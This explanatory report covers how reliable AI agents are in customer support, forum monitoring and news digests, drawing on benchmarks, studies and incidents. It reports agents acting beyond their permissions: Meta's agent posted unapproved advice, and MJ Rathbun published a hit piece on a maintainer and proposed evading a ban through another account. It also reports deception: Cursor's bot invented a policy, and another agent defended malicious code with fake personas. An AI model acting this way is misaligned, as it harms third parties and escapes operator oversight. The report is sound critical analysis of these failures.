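Most evidence about newer models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best known for customer service is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that sells support agents. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent being tested must talk to the customer, follow a written company policy and use tools to read and change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. The best models now routinely succeed more than 80% of the time on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

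That score is less reliable than it looks, partly because an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but the database is also unchanged if the agent does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that, on the original τ-bench, an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Sierra's benchmark has since been revised, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, argues that the revised benchmark still contains tasks with no solution or no single right answer, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

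### Succeeding every time

Language models vary their output, so an agent that handles a ticket correctly on Monday may get an identical one wrong on Tuesday. τ-bench therefore introduced a second measure, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task. If the agent's chance of success on task *i* is *pᵢ*, and there are *N* tasks, then

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

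With *k* = 1, this measure is the ordinary average. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep the best, but it suits support tickets less well because a customer gets only one answer.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the first models tested, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2% of tasks. The 25% figure means it handled some tasks very reliably and others rarely or never.

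This difference matters a lot for a standing job. Suppose two agents both average 90%. One always gets nine out of ten types of ticket right and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is also 90%. The other has a 90% chance on every ticket, so its pass^8 is 43%. With the same traffic, both will make about the same number of mistakes in a month. The first agent's operator can stop the mistakes by sending the tenth type to staff, but the second agent has no type of ticket that is safe to leave to it. Testing each question only once may not reveal this.

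Average scores have improved faster than consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. Their definition of reliability is broader than pass^k and includes two problems that support agents face every day, which are recognizing when they are likely to fail and treating "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request.

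### A harder test: the bank

In the older τ-bench tasks, the agent is given the policy and tools at the start. A real support agent often has to search for them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank with 698 documents about products, procedures and internal rules. The agent can use some tools only after it has found the document that mentions them. Each of the 97 tasks needs, on average, information from 18.6 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

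| Result on the banking tasks | One attempt | All four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best results in the original paper, March 2026 | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Best model in the paper when given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Sierra's later update | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Finding the policy is only part of the difficulty. Even with every necessary document in its context window, the best model failed on most tasks (second row). Shi and colleagues had language models sort the failures into types. In about 23%, the agent searched badly or assumed something it should have asked about. In about 14.5%, it lost track of how several products affect one another. Some agents also did steps in the wrong order. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open. Many agents took the requests in the order she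 made them. In roughly 4% of failures, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it, for example that the bank had already approved a dispute. Customers can make such claims by mistake or put misleading text into a ticket on purpose.

Sierra reports that the rate of success on all four attempts more than doubled after launch, from a starting point of 9.3%. The paper's best figure is 13.4%, and measured from there the increase is about 50%. The 9.3% probably comes from the search method that did best on one attempt, while another method did better on four. Sierra also let the newer models choose among several search methods, so some of the gain may come from that choice rather than from the models.

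By the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the best score, 51.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test. Two other models were within a point of it, a difference of less than one task out of 97. Artificial Analysis gives no figure for repeated attempts. Progress over nine months has been quick, but the best agent still fails on about half of these tasks. Shi and colleagues deliberately made them hard. A normal queue contains many simpler questions, such as how to change an address, so an operator shouldn't expect an agent to fail on half of all real tickets.

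An operator can learn more about how an agent will handle their own queue from a small version of this test than from any public score. They can run the agent in a test account four times on each of 50 old tickets with known correct outcomes, then list the ticket types it got right every time.

### What "resolved" can mean

Companies that sell support agents usually report a different number, the share of cases that the agent resolves without a person. On 22 July, OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for building agents that answer customers by voice or chat and take approved actions on their accounts. OpenAI says that Presence answers the company's own English-language support line and resolves 75% of incoming issues without human assistance. It also says that its Codex agent proposed changes that reduced handovers to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days.

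These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and it doesn't give the number of calls or define "resolved". It says Presence met or exceeded the benchmarks it uses to grade human support, but doesn't say what those benchmarks are or how Presence compared with human support.

The definition matters because a call can end without a transfer even when the caller wasn't helped. Suppose 1,000 people call and 750 of the calls end without a transfer. Of those 750 callers, 600 got what they needed, 100 hung up because they couldn't reach a person, and 50 wrote an email the next day. If the company counts every call without a transfer as resolved, it reports 75%, although the agent helped only 60% of callers. Transfers can fall because the agent has improved or because it has become harder to ask for a person, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

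An operator can separate these cases by counting repeat contacts through every channel, not just the one the agent works in. This count still misses customers who gave up for good. To find them, the operator has to check the outcome, such as whether the refund arrived, or call back a random sample of customers and ask.

### Klarna and Cursor

The Swedish payments company Klarna became the standard example of a firm that replaced support staff with AI and regretted it. In early 2024 it said its chatbot could do the work of over 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reported that he planned to hire staff so that customers could always speak to a person.

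But Klarna kept using the chatbot. The new recruits would work remotely and log in when they wanted, and according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside firms. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left.

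By November Klarna was claiming more for the AI. CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025) reports that the agent now did the work of more than 853 full-time agents, and GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) adds Siemiatkowski's claim that it had saved $60 million. In February 2026 he expected total staff to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Yet in July 2026 IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* still presented Klarna as a company that had changed course. The change Klarna made was to its promise to customers that they could reach a person. None of its published numbers measures how many customers got a correct answer, since "the work of 853 agents" is a measure of volume.

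The Cursor case was smaller but more instructive about how an agent fails. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, noticed that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to support, and an AI named "Sam" replied that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, and the logouts came from a bug in a recent change. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologized publicly and said that customers could use several machines. Cursor refunded the user who had contacted support and began to label AI-written support emails.

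Sam's mistake came at the policy step. No document explained the logouts, and the model made up a plausible explanation. An operator can guard against this by requiring the agent to link the exact policy it relies on, and to hand the case to a person if it can't find one. The invented policy also hid a bug that several customers were reporting, because each report now looked like a question with a ready answer. A company that tracked only the number of closed tickets would have missed the problem.

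### Who answers for a wrong reply

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who pays when a chatbot gives a customer false information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, as stated on another page of its site, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

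The tribunal rejected what it described as the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees.

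The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the amount was trivial. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would apply at least as well to a modern agent. Operators should assume that they are responsible for what their agents tell customers. A contract may let an operator recover some of the cost from its supplier, but the operator is still responsible to the customer. The cost also grows if a persistent agent gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

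Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has also required companies to tell customers when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice has to be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A firm that buys a finished support agent can expect the vendor to build in the notice, while a firm that builds its own is probably the provider. Fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

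An unlabelled email from "Sam" would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule probably doesn't cover an agent that only sorts tickets, or drafts replies for an employee to check and send, because the customer never interacts with the agent directly.

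## What goes right and wrong when an agent watches a forum?

Unlike customers who send support tickets, forum members mostly write to one another, so an agent watching a forum has to work out which posts concern its operator. A post may also become relevant hours after it appears. On each run, the agent fetches recent posts, drops those it has already seen, judges which of the rest are relevant, checks older threads that have changed, and sends a report or stays silent.

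An agent can recognize an urgent post that a keyword alert would miss, and it can check every board overnight, which no volunteer will keep doing for long. But it can easily lose track of a conversation that continues between runs.

A carelessly built version of the housing charity's forum agent, which should report urgent deadlines, unanswered questions and replies that contradict the guides, might handle one thread like this:

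| Time | What happens in the thread | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 9:40 | A tenant asks how much notice a landlord has to give | Finds no deadline and adds the post to its list of seen posts |
| Monday, 10:15 | The tenant edits the post to add that the court hearing is on Thursday | Skips the post because it is on the list |
| Monday, 14:20 | Another member replies, "Just don't turn up, judges love that" | Reports the joke as advice that contradicts a guide, and stops counting the question as unanswered |
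| Tuesday, 11:30 | The tenant writes, "They've moved it to tomorrow" | Reads only this reply, can't tell what "it" is, and stays silent |

By Wednesday, the day of the hearing, staff have received one message, and it is about a joke.

Edited posts are the easiest of these problems to fix. The agent's software can store each post's number with a hash, a short code computed from the post's text. If the text changes, so does the hash, and the agent reads the post again. The agent will reread some posts where only a typo was corrected, but that takes very little extra work.

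Sarcasm is harder. A model that sees the whole thread will probably recognize this joke, but it won't recognize every one. The false report wastes a few seconds of an adviser's time. The joke did more harm by turning off the 24-hour check, because the agent counted any reply as an answer. A better rule would keep a question open until somebody has answered it or the tenant says the problem is solved.

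The model needs the opening post and the replies in between to understand a reply like "They've moved it to tomorrow". But rereading every thread on every run would be wasteful. If the forum has 60 open threads of 40 posts each, and a post averages 100 tokens, the model would read 240,000 tokens an hour, or nearly 5.8 million a day. If a script first finds the three threads that have changed, the model reads only 12,000 tokens an hour. ByteDance's ticket system similarly rechecks a ticket after each new message.

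A popular thread can crowd out an important one before the model has judged either. Suppose the software passes only the 100 newest posts to the model each hour. If an argument about rent strikes produces 95 posts in an hour and the other boards produce 12, at least seven posts never reach the model. Limiting the number of posts from any one thread would prevent this. Posts over the limit can wait for the next run.

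An operator can test for all of these errors by replaying a month of old threads hour by hour, with the edits in their original order. A test on the finished threads would be too easy, since the opening post would already include the hearing date.

### An agent inside the forum

Some forum software now comes with agents built in. *AI bot*, a guide for administrators of the open-source forum software Discourse, explains how to set them up. An administrator writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and decides which groups of members may use it. Members can call the agent by mentioning it in a public thread or sending it a message, and the administrator can turn off either option.

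The agent can only look things up with Search and Read, but Flag Post lets it draw attention to a post, and other tools let it edit or lock posts and close or delete threads. If it flags a harmless post, a moderator spends a minute checking it, but if it deletes a thread in which a tenant was getting help, the tenant loses the advice and may not know why. Discourse has a setting that requires human approval before certain actions, and deletion seems an obvious one to include.

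An agent can also miss posts or images. Administrators can save money by capping the number of earlier posts that the model receives, but Discourse warns that this makes the agent "forget" older content. In the discussion below the guide, one user wanted summaries of project journals with several hundred posts written over four or five months. The Read tool passed on only 100 posts, even after the user had set the maximum to 999. Another participant recommended Discourse's research agent, but at the time it couldn't process images. On a tenants' forum, either limit could cause the agent to miss the key fact, since people often post a photo of the letter they have received.

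The guide contains no figures on how accurately agents flag posts, so the people running a forum have to measure precision and recall themselves, as with support tickets.

### The unapproved reply at Meta

If an agent can post as well as read, people may act on what it writes, as an employee did at Meta. The news site The Information first reported this in March 2026, after seeing an internal incident report.

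A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, as was normal there. Another engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question. According to OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*, the agent posted an answer without asking that engineer for permission. The answer was wrong. By following it, an employee gave other staff access to company and user data they had no right to see.

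The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. A spokesperson said that a person could also have given bad advice. Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1 After Unapproved Post* reports that, according to Meta, the agent took no technical action beyond posting, and the exposure was caused by changes people made afterward.

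That explains the immediate cause reasonably well, but it leaves out the check that the agent skipped. The engineer had asked for an analysis and would presumably have read it before passing anything on. They might have missed the error too, but they never had the chance to check. Whatever its instructions were, the agent was evidently able to post. With read-only access, it could have given its answer only to the engineer.

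This agent was working on a single request, and the person who made it was probably at their desk. An agent that checks a forum every hour has nobody waiting for its answer, so an unapproved reply could stay up much longer before anyone noticed.

### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

A month earlier, an agent with a standing job on GitHub had done a different kind of harm. GitHub is also a forum of sorts, where people discuss problems with a program in threads called issues and propose changes to its code in pull requests, which the project's maintainers review.

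The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and was assigned to find small bugs in scientific software and offer fixes. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that its operator, who remains anonymous, had told it to set up scheduled jobs for checking its mentions on GitHub, finding projects, writing code and opening pull requests. Running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts protected the operator's files, but it did not protect other people, because the agent could post on GitHub and its own blog without approval.

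The operator supervised the agent very little, mostly through short messages such as "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want." They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* reports that on 10 February 2026 the agent sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three files, and claimed that this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The request addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", which marks simple tasks for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, explaining that the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors.

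About 30 to 40 minutes later, the agent published a blog post about Shambaugh. It had looked up his past contributions and personal projects, and it argued that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh says some of the details were made up. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the pull request and added, as Willison recorded, "Judge the code, not the coder." The comment received 245 thumbs down and 7 thumbs up. Later on 11 February, the agent published another post admitting that it had broken the project's code of conduct, and apologized in the thread.

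By then the attack was public. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the GitHub thread. He didn't count them, but it makes sense that readers who saw only one side often believed it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and withdrew the article.

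The operator came forward in mid-February, called the project a "social experiment" and apologized to Shambaugh. They claimed they had not asked for the attack or read it before it appeared. They say that when the agent told them about the negative reactions, they only replied, "You should act more professional." They left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

They also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that everything else was "fair game". Other users' versions include two cautions that the MJ Rathbun file lacks. AZ Computer Guru's *SOUL.md* (2026) advises the agent to be careful with external actions, and another *SOUL.md*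 adds that it should ask before taking any when in doubt.

The operator couldn't tell which model had added or changed some lines in the agent's instruction file, including "Don't stand down". They suspected that the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a discussion site for OpenClaw agents. If so, an operator who reviewed the file only on the first day would not have known what instructions the agent had by the tenth.

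No outsider can verify how much of this the agent did on its own. The speed of its response fits an automated process, but Willison pointed out that anyone can easily prompt a bot to behave this way while staying in full control. Shambaugh believes the operator and thinks the danger is much the same either way. The difference matters a lot for estimating how often agents attack people unprompted, which this case can't establish. It matters less to other operators, because either way this operator had chosen to let the agent publish without review.

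### What agents cost a community, and the rules it makes

Even polite contributions from agents take up volunteers' time. If an agent opens ten pull requests a day and each takes a maintainer 15 minutes to assess, maintainers spend two and a half hours a day on them, while the operator pays only for the model. In his first post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes a surge of low-quality contributions enabled by coding agents and says maintainers were struggling to keep up with reviews.

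An agent that answers issues can also take work meant for beginners, as MJ Rathbun did. Shambaugh had found the possible speedup himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change, so that a beginner could learn how the project works by doing a small but real task. When an agent takes the task, beginners lose that exercise, and a maintainer's feedback doesn't turn the agent into a regular member of the project. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

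Moltbook was an early example of a forum where posting takes no effort. *Agents Unleashed* reports that users directed over a million agents to open accounts there within days, and that the agents filled it with manifestos, stories about their lives and spam. The site is poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, since 404 Media found that much of the activity came from people pretending to be agents. A moderator would still have had to remove the spam, whoever posted it.

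matplotlib already had a rule when MJ Rathbun arrived. Any new code needs a person behind it who can show that they understand the changes. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, explained in the thread that the project expects "the person who runs the agent to review the code." According to Longterm Wiki, LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, adopted a similar policy in January 2026 and bars AI tools from its "good first issue" tasks. The data-transfer project cURL took a different approach. It had been paying for reports of security flaws, and it ended those payments because of low-quality AI-generated submissions. Fedora, Gentoo, Rust and QEMU have adopted policies of their own on AI contributions.

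The matplotlib and LLVM rules shift the work of checking back to the person who benefits from the agent. Operators can still use an agent if they read each contribution before it goes out, but the rules effectively exclude an agent that posts while its operator is asleep, even if its code is good.

### Should forums allow labelled agents?

A ban on all agents would have drawbacks too. On the charity's forum, a tenant who posts at midnight about a hearing the next morning may get no answer in time. A clearly labelled agent could reply with a link to the relevant guide and an emergency helpline number. On Discourse, members can also summon an agent themselves, so its replies need not be intrusive.

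The projects are short of review time, and somebody has to review a contribution before they can judge its quality. This makes it hard to judge contributions only by their quality, as MJ Rathbun demanded and some people would prefer. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the whole dispute by rejecting the code for its weak performance gain, without mentioning who had sent it. That might have worked once, but it doesn't save review time.

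The stronger argument for allowing labelled agents is that a ban gives operators a reason to hide them. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, which is how Shambaugh knew that the rule applied. After he rejected the code, the agent suggested closing the request and reopening it from a different account. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) describes more deliberate deception by an agent that used invented personas to mislead developers and defend malicious code. Labels can't stop such agents, but if honest ones may take part openly, moderators can treat concealment itself as a reason to remove an account.

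Some members won't welcome an agent even if it is clearly labelled. An OpenClaw agent named Ember left a long comment under Shambaugh's post. The comment stated that Ember was an agent and that its human had posted the text. One reader replied that nobody was reading this "AI generated slop", but another said they had read it and found some value in it.

Labeling an agent's reply doesn't make its advice safe to follow. The agent's reply at Meta was labeled, according to Particle.news' *Meta Probes Sev 1 Security Incident After Rogue Internal AI Exposed Data*, but an employee acted on it anyway. MJ Rathbun's label lacked the most useful detail, a person to contact. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the operator to come forward, and reporters got no reply from the e-mail address connected to the account. A forum that admits agents should therefore require the name of someone who will answer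 complaints and can switch the agent off.

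## Can an agent be trusted to follow the news?

Following the news is harder than answering a question about it, because on every run the agent has to decide what the reader doesn't know yet. It must identify stories that are new since the last run, recognize when several articles describe the same event, notice corrections, and report when nothing relevant has happened.

Suppose an agent's Monday digest for a housing charity reports that a tribunal has ordered a landlord to repay a tenant three times the deposit. On Tuesday the agent finds four more articles about the case. Three are copies of one news agency report, and the fourth adds that the landlord will appeal. Only the appeal is news to someone who read Monday's digest. On Wednesday the news agency corrects its report to say that the tribunal ordered the landlord to repay twice the deposit. No new article appears, but the charity's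 staff need to know, since they may already have given a tenant the wrong figure.

Researchers have studied parts of this task since at least 2008, when the US standards agency NIST tested programs on summarizing new articles for a reader who had already seen an earlier set. Most of the recent studies instead test chatbots on single questions. These tests measure how well a model finds and reports facts, which a digest also depends on, but not whether an agent can keep track of a story for weeks.

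### What journalists found wrong with AI answers

One of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

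| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | 31% | Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited article didn't contain it |
| Accuracy | 20% | Gemini wrote that a new UK law would ban buying disposable vapes, when it banned selling and supplying them |
| Missing context | 14% | Gemini drew on Russian government sites for an answer about Putin's time in office and left out the constitutional changes that extended it |
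| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Copilot turned a politician's praise of NATO into a plain statement |

The table has no separate row for outdated information because the journalists counted it under accuracy, where it was among the most common problems. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

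Assistants had particular trouble with developing stories. When the journalists asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. Each death toll may have been correct on the day an outlet published it, so an agent has to compare dates as well as check that a source supports the number.

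The 45% isn't an error rate for a typical digest. Gemini raised it a lot, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with at most 24% for any other assistant. The journalists also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's articles where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used. Some questions, such as whether Orbán is a dictator, are also harder to answer fairly than a question about a court ruling.

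### Have the error rates fallen?

In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% of 237 in the second, even though the first test had used mostly paid versions of the assistants. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

There is no sign of a third round. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results.

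The best newer evidence, from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. For two weeks in February 2026, the study tested six chatbots on each day's BBC reporting, using a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly, including Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%, while GPT-5 answered 85% correctly. On a smaller set of questions without answer options, scores were 16 to 17% lower on average.

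Earlier systems did much worse on similar tests, so chatbots have become better at finding specific facts in well-indexed news. But a chatbot can pick the right number from five options and still cite the wrong article or present a politician's opinion as fact. The BBC/EBU journalists would have marked it down for either error, and nobody seems to have repeated their broader test on current models.

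More than 70% of the errors in the February test came from finding the wrong article or none at all. When a chatbot found the right one, it nearly always gave the right answer. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) provides similar evidence. When AI browsers summarized an article that was already open, a language model judged that the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted only 2.5%.

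Suzgun and colleagues also put subtle false premises into some questions. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on questions with true premises dropped to between 19% and 70%. A standing instruction can acquire a false premise without anyone editing it. If the charity tells its agent in March to report progress on an eviction bill, and the government withdraws the bill in June, every later run wrongly assumes that the bill is still under consideration. The agent might then present an old committee hearing as progress. Operators should therefore reread their instructions regularly and use wording such as "report any change in the status of the bill, including its withdrawal".

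Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to a recurring task. The British fact-checking organisation asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Housing law differs between England and Scotland, so the second mistake could easily turn up in the charity's digest.

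### A digest every morning

The closest test of an actual news digest comes from a journalism professor in Québec. J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* describes how he asked seven AI tools every morning in September 2025 for the day's five most important news events in Québec, each with a three-sentence summary and a link to an article. He recorded 839 responses but seems to have counted each news item separately, since seven tools would give only about 210 replies in a month.

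Only 37% of the responses included a complete, working link. The summary was accurate in 47% of them and partly accurate in just over 45%. The worst errors would have misled readers. Gemini reported a strike by school bus drivers and cited a news outlet that doesn't exist, when a technical fault in electric buses had caused the disruption. Aria, the Opera browser's assistant, gave the wrong winner for a Montréal cycling race, naming a rider who had won a race in Québec City two days earlier.

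A subtler problem was that the summaries of 111 stories drew conclusions that no source supported. One said an accident had "reignited the debate" on rural road safety, but the professor found no such debate in the cited article. His prompt may have contributed, because a short accident report doesn't contain enough news for three sentences, and a vague remark about the accident's significance is an easy way to fill the third.

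A quota on the number of stories, like the one in the freeCodeCamp tutorial, creates the same pressure. Suppose relevant housing news turns up at random, at an average of two stories a day. About one day in seven will have none, and about 19 days in 20 will have fewer than five, so an agent that must deliver five will have to pad the list nearly every morning.

Chatbots under pressure to pad a news digest seldom decline to answer. In the BBC/EBU study, they refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first test. Readers can't easily detect padding, because a padded digest looks as complete as a good one.

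OpenAI made the daily digest a product with ChatGPT Pulse, introduced in September 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Pulse did research overnight, based on the user's chats, feedback and any connected calendar or email, and presented the results each morning as a set of cards. OpenAI warned that some would not be useful, for instance because they gave tips for a project the user had already finished. Such tips are an example of the familiar problem of outdated information, in this case about the user's own life. The morning reports of OpenAI's Dots and the daily brief of Anthropic's Duet follow the same pattern. There don't seem to be any public figures on how accurate these digests are or what they leave out.

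An operator who writes their own instructions can remove most of the pressure. "Up to five stories" is better than "five stories", and "one to three sentences" is better than "three sentences". The agent should also have a standard sentence for empty days, such as "No relevant changes since yesterday; 43 articles read from 9 of 9 sources." These numbers serve the same purpose as the forum agent's log, provided the software, not the model, counts the articles.

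### Copies and corrections

Before an agent can report an event once, it has to recognize that several articles describe it. A script can find most plain copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, cut articles into overlapping sequences of five words and compared articles from different outlets by their Jaccard similarity:

J = sequences found in both articles / sequences found in either article

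If two articles have 300 sequences each and share 240, 360 different sequences occur in at least one of them, and J = 240 / 360 = 0.67. Metales and colleagues treated pairs with a J of about 0.6 or higher as copies. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because many copies lay outside the sample. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs and found 27 false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. Most of the others were news agency stories or articles shared among newspapers with the same owner.

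Copies waste the reader's time, but they can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, along with one report of the claim or three identical reports from different outlets. In some trials a note explained that the three were reprints of a single story. The models accepted the false claims at these rates:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
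| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4, small models of the kind an operator might run on their own computer to save money, treated copies as confirmation and practically ignored the note that the copies had one source. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed almost anything after one report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used the note. The models had no other way to check a claim about a person who doesn't exist, so they would probably accept fewer falsehoods about real events. Newer models may also handle copies better.

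Telling a small model to discount copies therefore isn't enough, and removing them first works better. Metales and colleagues tested this on real articles into which they had inserted claims. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

This filter caught 92% of reprints with light edits but none of the articles that language models had reworded. Comparing the names in two articles worked well on machine rewrites, but it recognized only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source. An agent should therefore also record where each report says its information came from, so that the charity counts two newspapers relying on the same landlord association's press release as one source.

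To catch corrections, the software must not discard a page just because the agent has seen its address before. *ORACLE* (2025), which follows Finnish news for a university, detects edits by comparing page hashes and stores each changed page as a new version. If the agent cites five stories a day and a script rechecks each cited page every morning for two weeks, the script fetches about 70 pages each morning, and the model needs to read only those that have changed.

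The agent must then connect the change to what it told the reader earlier, so it needs a record of past digests. A correction should have its own line at the top: "The figure in Monday's digest, three times the deposit, was wrong. The correct figure is twice the deposit." If the agent rewrote the summary without comment, people who had read Monday's digest would still believe the wrong figure.

Copies also make corrections harder. When the news agency corrects its report, three newspapers may keep the old figure, and an agent that counts articles will accept that figure. Published corrections also don't always reach the models. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it published its fact checks.

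### Sources the agent can't read, or shouldn't trust

Many news publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and others charge for access. This rarely keeps an agent from finding a big story. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four models with web search on 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. The models covered the content of 64% of the paywalled articles, often because another outlet had a free version, and 70% of the free ones.

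But a second-hand version may lack the detail that mattered, and an exclusive in a small local paper may have no free version at all. The reader often can't tell which version the agent used. The models named a Canadian source in the text of only 28% of their answers, although 52% contained a link to one. This matters because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Users can remedy this by asking for sources directly. When Bridgman and Owen did so, the models named them in 74% to 97% of answers.

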